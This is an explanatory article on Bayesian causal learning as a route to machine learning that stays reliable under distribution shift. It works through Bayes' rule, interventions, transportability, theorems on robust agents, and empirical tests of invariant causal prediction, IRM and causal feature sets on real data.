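# Bayesian learning of causal theories as a route to reliable machine learning

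## Learning, causes and changed conditions: the basic ideas

Bayesian learning of causal theories is an approach to machine learning in which a program considers many cause-and-effect explanations of its data at once. It gives each explanation a probability, based on how plausible the explanation was beforehand and how well it fits the data, and predicts by averaging over all of them. Ordinary training instead adjusts a single neural network until it fits the data, then uses that network for every prediction. Advocates of the Bayesian causal approach expect it to be more reliable when conditions change, and they expect disagreement among the explanations to show when the learner should be careful. The approach combines Bayesian statistics with causal modelling, and following the arguments about it requires some knowledge of both.

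### When conditions change

A learner's examples come from particular settings, such as certain hospitals, years or kinds of people. The *training distribution* is the statistical pattern of the situations those examples came from. *Distribution shift* is a difference between that pattern and the pattern in the situations where the learner is used.

In the spring of 2020, many American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that scores patients for their risk of sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) and alerts staff when the score is high. COVID-19 changed the mix of patients on the wards within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before a hospital's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after. The number of alerts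 per day rose by 43%, although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, after nurses reported too many of them.

The shift is certain, but Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their study doesn't show that the program's predictions got worse. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may well have been right.

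Several studies had found that AI weather forecasts did worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking hot days. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) revisited the question using forecasts that give a range of outcomes with probabilities. They counted a 2022 land temperature as a record if it was above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every run of the leading European physics-based ensemble, while 9% to 17% were hotter than every run of WeatherNext 2, an AI model. The earlier studies had mostly tested AI models that output a single number, an estimate of the average of the possible outcomes, which is nearly always milder than the extreme. WeatherNext 2 probably also did well because a record temperature in one place is ordinary in another,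 so the global data it was trained on may have included similar conditions.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the arithmetic of changing one's mind in proportion to the evidence. The probability of a hypothesis after seeing some data is proportional to its probability beforehand, times the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data that actually turned up. With $H$ for the hypothesis and $D$ for the data:

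$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

Here $P(H)$ is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before the data. $P(D \mid H)$ is the *likelihood*, which measures fit. $P(H \mid D)$ is the *posterior*, the probability after the data. The denominator adds up prior times likelihood over every hypothesis under consideration, so that the posteriors sum to one. (They sum to one even if every hypothesis on the list is false, which will matter a good deal later.)

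Suppose a car starts on 95% of mornings with a sound battery and 60% with a failing one, and its driver is initially 90% sure that the battery is sound. One morning the car does not start. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of a failed start gives 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for a sound battery and 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.040 for a failing one. Dividing each by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 53% and 47%. The probability of a sound battery drops from 90% to 53% after one failed start because such a failure is eight times as likely with a failing battery.

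Will the car start tomorrow? A driver who settles on the more probable hypothesis will answer 95%. The Bayesian answer is the *posterior predictive*, the average of all the hypotheses' predictions, each counted in proportion to its posterior:

$$P(y \mid D) = \sum_H P(y \mid H)\,P(H \mid D)$$

The weighted average is 0.53 × 0.95 + 0.47 × 0.60, or about 79%. Averaging is attractive because it gives the driver who uses it a reason to book a taxi for an important appointment, which the driver who estimates 95% lacks despite having seen the same evidence.

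### Causal models and interventions

The hypotheses in Bayes' rule can be anything that assigns probabilities to data. In this approach they describe causes, which requires extra notation because ordinary equations don't show which variable causes which. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives the example of a disease of severity $x$ and a symptom of severity $y$, linked by $y = \beta x + u$, where $u$ stands for everything else that affects the symptom. Rearranging this equation gives $x = (y - u)/\beta$, which looks as if the symptom caused the disease. The geneticist Sewall Wright dealt with this problem in 1921 by drawing arrows from causes to effects alongside the equations.

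A *structural causal model* builds the direction in. It is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable's value from its direct causes and some independent noise:

$$V_i = f_i(\text{direct causes of } V_i,\; U_i)$$

The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, with the right-hand side producing the left. The noise terms $U_i$ stand for whatever the modeller leaves unexplained. Some versions of the theory let the noise terms depend on one another to represent hidden common causes. Each equation is a *mechanism*. A whole model of this kind is a *causal theory* when a learner treats it as one hypothesis among several about how its data arose.

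The car again supplies an example, this time one that the computer scientist David Heckerman used in the 1990s. The battery $B$ and the fuel supply $F$ determine whether the car starts, $S$, and starting determines whether it moves, $M$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
B &= U_B \\
F &= U_F \\
S &= f_S(B, F, U_S) \\
M &= f_M(S, U_M)
\end{aligned}
$$

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside. In the model, this means replacing that variable's equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. Pearl writes this as $do(X = x)$. We find the effect of $do(B = \text{flat})$ by replacing the first line with $B = \text{flat}$ and running the remaining three as before.

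The requirement to leave the other variables alone is strict. In *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks*, Heckerman points out that emptying the battery fluid onto the ground counts as setting the battery, but blowing up the car doesn't, because it gets rid of the fuel as well as ruining the battery.

### Seeing and doing

$P(Y \mid X)$ is the probability of $Y$ among cases where $X$ happened to occur, and $P(Y \mid do(X))$ is its probability when somebody makes $X$ occur. $Y$ can be more likely than average in cases where $X$ happened to occur, even if making $X$ occur would reduce its probability. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, mention that the students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, and ask whether struggling students should therefore spend less. Presumably they should not, because students with an aptitude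 for the subject finish sooner and also score better.

Some invented numbers make the reversal visible. Let half the students be quick and half slow, and let the chance of a high grade be:

| | Little time | A lot of time |
|---|---|---|
| Quick students | 80% | 90% |
| Slow students | 30% | 50% |

More time helps everyone. But suppose 80% of the quick students and 20% of the slow ones spend little time. Then the students who spend little time are mostly quick, and 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70% of them get high grades. Those who spend a lot of time are mostly slow, and 58% of them get high grades. Anyone who sees the records without knowing the students' aptitude will find that less time goes with better grades.

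Now let the school order everybody to spend little time. This replaces the mechanism that used to set study time, so the students who spend little time are no longer mostly quick; they are half and half, like the school as a whole. High grades fall to 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%, from 64% before the order. An order to spend a lot of time would have raised them to 70%. With $T$ for time, $G$ for a high grade and $a$ for aptitude, the two calculations differ in one term:

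$$P(G \mid T) = \sum_a P(G \mid T, a)\,P(a \mid T)$$

$$P(G \mid do(T)) = \sum_a P(G \mid T, a)\,P(a)$$

If the school had assigned study time by lottery from the start, $P(a \mid T)$ would equal $P(a)$ and the two answers would be the same, which is why randomised trials work.

Collecting the same records from a million more students would have made the 70% and 58% estimates more precise, but the school's order would still have failed. Pearl points out that a probability distribution alone does not determine how it would change if outside conditions changed. That information has to come from causal assumptions about which relationships stay the same or, as Lange and Kording add, from a different kind of data, such as the results of interventions. The school's order is also a distribution shift, caused by the school itself.

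### Where the idea came from

None of these ideas is new. Pearl set out the basic elements of structural causal models in the mid-1990s, extending Wright's diagrams to relationships of any mathematical form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* calls Pearl's book and one by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines the two most influential works in the field.

In the same years, statisticians and computer scientists began applying Bayes' rule to the graphs, treating each possible arrangement of arrows as a hypothesis with a posterior probability. Heckerman's 1995 paper cites nine such studies from 1990 onwards. In most of this work, the arrows encoded which variables are statistically independent of each other, and a graph read that way cannot be used to predict the effect of an intervention. Heckerman identified further assumptions under which the same methods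 could learn causal graphs.

Psychologists then asked whether people do something similar. The leading theories of the time could be read as describing only how people estimate the strength of arrows they already know exist. In 2000, Tenenbaum and Griffiths argued in *Structure learning in human causal induction* that a full account must also explain how people learn which arrows exist, and they modelled that learning as Bayesian inference. People often reach causal conclusions from one or a few observations, far too few for statistics alone. In 2002, Tenenbaum and Griffiths attributed this to strong prior knowledge, intuitive theories that narrow the range of causal models a person considers. *Theory-Based Causal Induction* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2009) develops the idea at full length.

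Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made the link to AI safety in his May 2023 essay *AI Scientists*. He proposed training large neural networks to approximate a posterior over theories, which could be causal, and to answer questions using the posterior predictive. The original case for safety was mostly that such a system would have no goals and take no actions. The version of the essay now online adds that it could veto other systems' actions when the probability of major harm exceeds a tiny threshold. A second essay by Bengio, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024), made that veto central to the plan. The plan has since grown into the "Scientist AI" design described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal safety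 argument for that design.

### Three separate claims

The 2024 essay runs together three claims that are better kept apart:

1. Causal theories carry over to new conditions.
2. A posterior keeps rival theories in play.
3. The resulting caution is useful for safety.

A causal model should carry over to changed conditions because it covers interventions on any of its variables, so a single set of mechanisms yields predictions for a whole family of distributions. Bengio concludes that the prior should favour causal explanations. But the essay says that a *good* causal model generalises in this way, and a model can be causal without being good. For example, a theory in which study time affects grades and nothing affects both is a well-formed causal theory. Fitted to the school's records, it would have predicted 70% high grades after the order to work less, but the actual figure was 55%.

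Even unlimited observational data can be consistent with several causal graphs, which together form a *Markov equivalence class*. Ordinary training tends to settle on one explanation and keep no record of the others. A posterior retains them all, but it does not identify the correct one when the data are insufficient to do so. Pearl notes that the influence of a prior over ordinary statistical quantities tends to fade as data accumulate, whereas the influence of prior causal assumptions remains substantial however large the sample. A Bayesian learner's causal conclusions may therefore depend permanently on the assumptions its designers built in.

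Bengio's safety rule is to reject an action if any plausible theory predicts that it would cause major harm. The rule would block every action that would really cause such harm, provided that the correct theory is among the plausible ones and that a computer can search an astronomical number of candidates and find one that predicts the harm.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. A learner with one correct causal theory may predict the effects of an intervention very well but have no measure of its own uncertainty. A posterior over non-causal hypotheses can represent high uncertainty, but a learner that uses one may still get the effects of every intervention wrong. The weather models that Wessel and colleagues tested coped with record heat even though they are neural networks with no explicit causal theory, so success under changed conditions is not by itself evidence for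 causal theories.

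## Why a causal theory can predict under conditions never seen

Causal theories should carry over to new conditions if most changes in the world alter only a few mechanisms. A learner that stores its knowledge of each mechanism separately can then keep nearly all of it. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual form of this argument, which has one mathematical step and two assumptions about the world, and depends mostly on the assumptions.

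### From mechanisms to predictions

Probability theory lets us write a joint distribution as a product of simpler terms, in whatever order we like. Take the altitude $A$ and average temperature $T$ of weather stations:

$$P(A, T) = P(A)\,P(T \mid A) = P(T)\,P(A \mid T)$$

Both products are correct and both fit the data equally well. Only the first follows the causal order, since altitude affects temperature and heating a weather station does not move it down the mountain. More generally, if the noise terms of a structural causal model are independent of one another, the distribution splits into one factor per mechanism:

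$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \text{direct causes of } X_i)$$

Schölkopf and colleagues use the weather stations to show why the order matters. Austria and Switzerland have different mountains, so the distribution of altitudes, $P(A)$, differs between them. Air cools with height in much the same way in both countries, so $P(T \mid A)$ hardly changes, and a model that has learned it in Austria can use it in Switzerland. $P(A \mid T)$ depends on both the physics and $P(A)$, so the model has to relearn it in Switzerland.

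The claim that $P(T \mid A)$ stays the same when $P(A)$ changes rests on an assumption, not on mathematics alone. The assumption is the principle of *independent causal mechanisms*: the mechanisms behind a system's variables neither influence nor contain information about one another. Changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were, and knowing one doesn't help us infer another. For example, a complete list of Austrian altitudes doesn't help us infer how fast air cools with altitude. The variables themselves can still be strongly correlated, as altitude and temperature are. Trygve Haavelmo and Herbert Simon worked on earlier versions of this idea in economics.

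The second assumption is the *sparse mechanism shift hypothesis*. Any change in a distribution must come from a change in at least one mechanism, and the hypothesis is that small changes usually affect only a few. If so, a learner that knows the mechanisms needs to relearn only those few, which should take fewer examples. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) says that a non-causal model needs to be retuned as a whole.

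Neither assumption is always safe. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, mention that assuming independent mechanisms amounts to assuming that no agents helped produce the data. Hospital managers who notice more fevers may change who goes to which ward, so that one mechanism changes in response to another. The sparse shift hypothesis is also worded for small changes, and the pandemic's effect on hospitals was large.

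### Two hospitals

Suppose an infection $X$ causes fever $Y$, and nurses choose a patient's ward $W$ by looking at the fever. The joint distribution is then

$$P(X, Y, W) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)\,P(W \mid Y)$$

Half of all patients have the infection. In both hospitals, 80% of infected patients have a fever and 80% of uninfected patients don't. The first hospital usually sends feverish patients to the east ward and everyone else to the west ward, so predicting fever for patients in the east ward and no fever for those in the west ward is right 95% of the time. The second hospital usually does the reverse, so the same rule is right 10% of the time there.

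Some records lack a temperature reading, and a program has to guess from the other two entries whether the patient had a fever. What is the best rule in the first hospital? The only hard cases are those where the clues conflict, such as an infected patient in the west ward. The two explanations have these weights:

- Fever, and an unusual choice of ward: 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04
- No fever, and the usual ward: 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19

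When the infection points to fever but the ward points to no fever, no fever is nearly five times as likely as fever. The same calculation shows that the ward is also the better guide in the opposite case, so the most accurate rule is to follow the ward every time and ignore the infection. This rule is right 95% of the time in the first hospital, but only 10% of the time in the second.

The causal predictor bases its prediction on the infection, the only direct cause of fever. It scores 80% in both hospitals because $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same in each.

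Ordinary training would pick the ward rule, and testing on fresh patients from the first hospital would confirm it as the better choice. *Learning Causal Models Online* (Javed, White and Bengio, 2020) reports a similar effect with coloured handwritten digits. When colour stopped going with the right answer, an ordinary learner's accuracy fell from 85% to 10%, while a learner trained to rely on stable features stayed at 75%.

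The causal predictor buys its stability by giving up 15 points in the first hospital. A full causal theory can do better, because it contains the ward mechanism too and can relearn it. In fact it may be able to do so without one temperature reading from the second hospital. Infection and ward agree in 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of the first hospital's records, but in only 26% of the second's. If the fever mechanism is unchanged, the rate $r$ at which ward and fever now agree must satisfy

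$$0.8\,r + 0.2\,(1 - r) = 0.26$$

which gives $r = 0.10$. The learner can now guess the opposite of what the ward used to mean, and be right 90% of the time.

The learner can know that only one mechanism has changed without knowing which one. Suppose it assumes instead that the ward rule is unchanged and that infection now has a different effect on fever. Infection and fever must then agree only 23% of the time, and this explanation fits the second hospital's incomplete records exactly as well as the correct one. But it implies that the ward rule is still 95% accurate, when it is really 10% accurate. A few temperature readings would show which mechanism changed, as would knowing that the second hospital arranges its wards differently.

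### Where the change falls

How well the causal predictor copes depends on which part of the system has changed. Imagine three separate changes at the first hospital:

| | Guess from infection | Guess from ward |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 80% | 95% |
| Infected share rises from 50% to 90% | 80% | 95% |
| Wards swap roles, as in the second hospital | 80% | 10% |
| A new drug cuts fever among the infected from 80% to 30% | 55% | 95% |

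The rise in infections is a shift in the inputs. Both rules keep their accuracy, but the shift matters to anyone who needs probabilities. The chance of fever given infection is still 80%, while the chance of fever for a patient in the west ward rises from 5% to 13%. Suppose a learner had stored the original data in reverse, as the probability of each ward, then of fever given ward, then of infection given fever. All three factors would now be wrong, although only the infected share has changed.

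Swapping the wards changes a mechanism other than the one that produces the outcome. Causal knowledge helps here because the causal predictor is unaffected, while the ward rule's accuracy collapses.

The drug changes the mechanism that produces the outcome, and knowing the causes does not prevent the resulting errors. The causal predictor still predicts fever in infected patients, although most of them no longer have one. It does much worse than the ward rule, which still works because nurses look at the fever itself. Nobody can say in advance which mechanism will change next, so anyone who uses only the causes assumes that the outcome's own mechanism will be the stable one.

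Whether a change counts as a shift in that mechanism depends partly on what the theory includes. If the theory included the drug as another cause of fever, and the learner had seen enough patients who took it, the drug's arrival would change only the inputs. Including a cause in this way helps when someone has thought to record it.

Even when only the inputs change, a correct causal graph may not be enough to predict correctly. A learner that has seen only stations below 1,000 metres may know that altitude affects temperature and still be wrong about 3,000 metres, unless it also has the right form of equation. Some changes are not interventions, such as Richens and Everitt's examples of introducing new variables and changing how cases are selected. Lange and Kording add that people readily apply what they know about cups to bowls because the objects are similar, and that structural causal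 models express such analogies awkwardly at best. They think this is one reason why causal models have not yet brought advances in some of the areas where people do well.

### Transportability

Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl developed a general theory of *transportability*, which is about when results from one population hold in another. The user draws a causal graph and marks the mechanisms that may differ between the two populations. The theory then determines whether the answer for the new population follows from the old results, and which quantities need to be measured in the new population.

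The students from the earlier example show how this works. Half of them were quick. Consider a second school where only 20% are. If aptitude is the only thing that differs, the answer for the second school (marked with a star) comes from reweighting:

$$P^*(G \mid do(T)) = \sum_a P(G \mid T, a)\,P^*(a)$$

If students were ordered to spend little time, 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40% would get high grades. If they were ordered to spend a lot, 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58% would. The second school only needs to measure its students' aptitude to make these predictions, without trying out either order. If grading standards might differ as well, the mark falls on the mechanism for grades, and this calculation is no longer valid.

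So, given the causal graph, transportability theory gives a definite answer for each question about whether causal knowledge transfers. It does not show that every learner that copes with new conditions must have causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt point out that the transportability conditions are necessary only when all of the learner's assumptions are about causal structure. Neural networks have other inductive biases, which might be enough in many real tasks.

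### Must a robust agent know the causes?

Richens and Everitt, of Google DeepMind, studied that question without assuming anything about how the agent works inside. They measure performance by *regret*, the gap between the agent's expected score and the best achievable. Their main theorem says that if an agent has zero regret under a large set of distribution shifts, then for almost all decision problems of the kind they study, its choices across those shifts determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the score. If the agent has a little regret, its choices determine an approximate causal model, which may miss weak arrows and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, they proved that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

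The proof works by watching where the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent decides whether to reserve a cooling blanket for each simulated patient. A reserved blanket gains one point if the patient has a fever and loses one if not, and reserving nothing scores zero. An observer who knows these scores wants to find $p$, the chance of fever when somebody sets the infection to "present", but can see only the agent's decisions. The observer announces a mixed intervention. With probability $q$ the simulator will set the infection to "present", and otherwise it will set the fever to "absent". Reserving a blanket then has an expected score of

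$$q\,\big(p - (1 - p)\big) - (1 - q) = 2pq - 1$$

The agent should reserve a blanket only if $q$ is above $1/(2p)$. If the observer raises $q$ gradually and the agent switches at 0.625, then $p$ must be 0.8. A similar test with the infection set to "absent" gives a 0.2 chance of fever. Setting the infection changes this chance, so the infection is a cause of fever. In larger problems, the observer first recovers the mechanisms of the variables that directly affect the score, then those of their causes, working back through the graph. In simulations, Richens and Everitt used the procedure to recover the causal models of randomly generated two-variable problems.

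The assumptions are demanding. The agent must do well under every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, including variables it cannot observe. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a constant or flipping yes to no. The list of variables must include all common causes, and the best policy must depend on the distribution. "Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, such as those where a variable affects how widely the score varies but not its average. The agent is also told which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that has to work out the shift for itself must know at least as much.

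The 2024 theorem also assumed that the agent's decision does not affect the variables its score depends on. This assumption holds for a program that labels images but not for a robot. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version without it.

No existing system is known to be robust to anything near this many shifts, so we can conclude little from the theorem about any particular system. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still imply some causal knowledge, but they do not prove it.

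The theorem is more informative about what training cannot do. If the training data leave open whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features, no learning method can guarantee low regret across all these shifts, however sophisticated the network. If one could, the resulting agent's choices would reveal the direction of causation, which the data do not determine.

### New goals and new conditions

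A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), studies agents that face new goals in a fixed environment. It shows that if an agent can pursue long sequences of subgoals, its choices reveal how the environment responds to its actions. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and its rules don't change over time.

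The proof again uses either-or choices. The agent must bring about a certain situation many times and take a certain action each time. With its first move it also commits to one of two bets: that a given result will follow at most $k$ times, or that it will follow more than $k$ times. The value of $k$ at which the agent switches bets shows roughly how likely it "takes" the result to be. If the agent's success rate is always at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible, on goals with up to $n$ subgoals, the estimate $\hat{P}$ of a transition probability $P$ satisfies

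$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1 - P)}{(n - 1)(1 - \delta)}}$$

For $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the probability of a result that follows 80% of the time can be recovered to within 6 percentage points. For a result that follows one time in a thousand, the permitted error is nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet this standard of competence without having learned that some rare outcome is possible. An agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model of any accuracy.

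In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's condition. Richens and colleagues still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

A world model in this sense contains less information than a causal theory. It gives the probability of each next state after each action, which is enough to plan for any goal. But suppose each state specifies whether infection and fever are present. Almost any table of transition probabilities is compatible both with infection causing fever and with fever causing infection. A planner that only uses its usual actions can work without this distinction, but it matters once somebody changes infection or fever from outside. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new conditions takes strictly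 more knowledge of the environment than adapting to new goals.

Later work relaxed the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, showed that agents cannot avoid learning about their environment by choosing at random, although randomness makes the recovered model less accurate. Cifuentes also extended the theorem to partly observed environments and reduced the number of goals an agent must master. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, required agents to do well only on average rather than on every test goal. This requirement is much more realistic, and the effects of interventions can still be recovered from agents that meet it. What would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment generally cannot be recovered, because it depends on how the noise terms link the two outcomes.

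Nayebi also found that when the agent sees only part of the state, good performance no longer reveals the hidden workings of the environment. Good performance still requires the agent's memory to distinguish histories with clearly different futures, at least where the test goals depend on the difference.

In most of these results, the agent gets a label for its task or its conditions, but a program that moves between hospitals may not get one. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study an agent that has to work out its surroundings from experience. Suppose two environments call for different actions in the same visible state, and any good policy has a fair chance of reaching that state. A near-optimal agent's memory must then differ between the two environments when it gets there, and if the agent has zero regret, the possible memories cannot overlap.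 This shows that the agent keeps track of which environment it is in, but not that it knows how that environment works. To recover the local dynamics from memory, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory is good enough to predict the value of actions for a set of extra test goals.

An engineer can also build in such a memory. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats each possible shift as an intervention on a causal model, and describes a planner that keeps a joint probability distribution over the current state and the shift that has occurred. In the hospital example, the planner would start with some probability that the wards had swapped roles and revise it after each temperature reading.

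## Do causal predictors hold up better on real data?

A learner usually has no causal graph, so it has to work out from its data which relationships will continue to hold. From 2016, researchers built methods that do this by comparing data from several sources, and the early results looked good. Since 2020, most tests of these methods on real data have given unfavorable results, and much of the later research is about why.

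### Searching for relationships that last

Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen published *invariant causal prediction* (ICP) in 2016. It needs data from several *environments*, such as different hospitals or years. If the mechanism that produces the outcome $Y$ is the same in all of them, and the data include all of $Y$'s direct causes, then $Y$ depends on those causes in the same way everywhere. ICP therefore tries every subset $S$ of the features and keeps each one whose relationship to $Y$ does not detectably differ between environments. It returns only the features that all the surviving subsets share:

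$$\hat{S} = \bigcap \,\{\, S : P^e(Y \mid X_S) \text{ is the same in every environment } e \,\}$$

The true set of direct causes should be among the subsets that pass the test, so any feature common to all of those subsets must be a direct cause. The method is often too cautious to be useful. With the two hospitals' records, infection alone passes the test, but so does the empty set, because half the patients at each hospital have a fever. These two subsets have no feature in common, so ICP returns nothing until somebody adds a hospital with a different infection rate. The number of subsets to test also doubles with each extra feature, reaching about 34 million for 25 features. ICP makes little sense for images, since single pixels don't cause anything interesting.

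Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They imagine a network that learns to tell cows from camels by the background, because most cows in its training photographs stand on grass, and then misclassifies a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that grass is an unreliable clue.

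Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits the network into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ on top of it. With $R^e$ for the average error in environment $e$, the goal is a representation for which one classifier is the best choice in every training environment at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \text{ for all } e$$

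This is an optimisation problem with more optimisation problems inside it, so Arjovsky and colleagues train on a simpler version. They fix $w$ at 1 and add a penalty of strength $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

The penalty measures how much the error in each environment would change if we scaled the network's output slightly up or down. It is zero when the current scale is right in every environment.

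### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a task in which a network classifies handwritten digits as low (0–4) or high (5–9). They flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a network that recognises every digit is right only 75% of the time. Then they coloured each image red or green. The colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

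If a network uses only colour, its confidence in log-odds should be $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ in the first environment and $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ in the second. Ordinary training on the pooled images gives 1.73. The best scaling of that output is 0.80 for the first environment and 1.27 for the second, so the penalty is positive. If a network uses only shape, the correct confidence is $\ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10$ in both environments, and the penalty is zero.

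| | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

This result is impressive because IRM removed most of the model's reliance on colour, even though the correlation between colour and label differed by only ten points between the training environments and never reversed. But someone has to choose $\lambda$, and if they have only the training environments, they will see 87.4% accuracy without the penalty and 70.8% with it. Choosing $\lambda$ by that accuracy would turn the penalty off.

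The success also proved fragile. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original IRM code on a different set of coloured digits, where it did no better than ordinary training, although a network that saw only greyscale images did the task perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reversed the roles of colour and shape, so that colour was the stable clue. The practical version of IRM failed most clearly there, so it does not simply find whatever clue is stable.

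The theory is also limited. Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee covers only linear models, and they tried to extend it to nonlinear ones but could not. The number of environments the guarantee requires can also grow with the number of features. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski showed that even in a simple linear setting, IRM can fail when there are too few environments for the number of unstable features. In the nonlinear case, they constructed predictors that satisfy the objective almost perfectly on the training environments but behave like an ordinarily trained network on sufficiently different data, which is where IRM is meant to help. This can happen because the penalty constrains the network only where there are training data.

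### DomainBed

Two of IRM's four inventors, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, ran the comparison that most changed opinion. Their *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a set of seven image benchmarks, each split into *domains* such as photographs, sketches and cartoons. A method trains on all but one domain and is tested on the one left out. They put the same effort into tuning every method, including ordinary training. No method, IRM included, beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average. Many of the gains in earlier papers presumably came from comparing new methods with badly tuned baselines. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing settings such as $\lambda$.

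A defender of causal prediction could still argue that these methods failed to find the causes. Giving the learner the causes directly would test that argument.

### Sixteen tables

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks that use tabular data about people. In each task, the test data differ from the training data in a way that occurs naturally. For instance, a model that predicts income is trained on data from other parts of the United States and tested on New England, and a model that predicts deaths in hospital is trained on other patients and tested on those insured by Medicare.

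The researchers sorted the features of each table by hand, using published research and the advice of a medical practitioner. They labeled a feature *causal* if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome was very unlikely to affect it. They labeled it *arguably causal* if an effect was merely plausible, or if the influence might run both ways. The arguably causal set includes the causal one. For diabetes, 4 of the 25 features were causal: sex, education, former smoking and marital status. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, since people change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure was *anti-causal*, meaning diabetes causes it.

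Nastl and Hardt trained 42,000 models for the main comparison. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the best accuracy, or were within the margin of error of it, in both familiar and new domains. Moving to a new domain reduced accuracy at least as much for models that used only causal features, and significantly more in 7 tasks. The one exception was predicting hospital deaths, where the causal model's accuracy held steady because it made the same prediction for nearly everyone.

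Eight tasks had the two or more training domains that IRM and four other causal methods need. None of these methods ever did better than an ordinary model given the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt applied ICP to six tasks, and it returned any causes in only one.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues compare these feature sets in *When Shifts Happen*, the slides of a 2026 conference talk. With a standard tree-based learner, accuracy in new domains was 69.9% for the causal features, 76.7% for the arguably causal ones and 77.0% for all features. With a neural network, the arguably causal features did slightly better than the full set, 73.8% to 73.3%. So most of the gap is between the narrow causal set and the broader, arguably causal one, and the features outside the broader set add little or nothing in this comparison.

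Later methods have produced broadly similar results. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) describes an invariance method that picked out more causal features than its ordinary counterpart on four of six real tables but was slightly less accurate overall. In *CGLearn*, Chowdhury and Terejanu (2024) update a feature's weight only when the environments agree on the direction and size of the change. Their method had lower errors than IRM and ICP in most synthetic tests, where the stable features were the causes.

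### Why the causal features lost

Nastl and Hardt accept the mathematical result that a predictor using all the direct causes has the best worst-case error if the outcome's mechanism stays fixed while everything else may change without limit. They doubt that real tabular data meets those conditions. Most replies to their study agree with them about this but disagree about what follows.

One reply is that the causal sets were incomplete. A theorem about all the direct causes implies little about a model that uses only a handful of them. The results support this reply well. For hospital deaths, Nastl and Hardt's causal set held 5 of 7,491 features, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the causal models mostly predicted the more common answer. The broader set did better than the narrow one in every task, up to the margin of error, and in 15 of 16 its loss of accuracy in new domains was indistinguishable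 from that of the full set.

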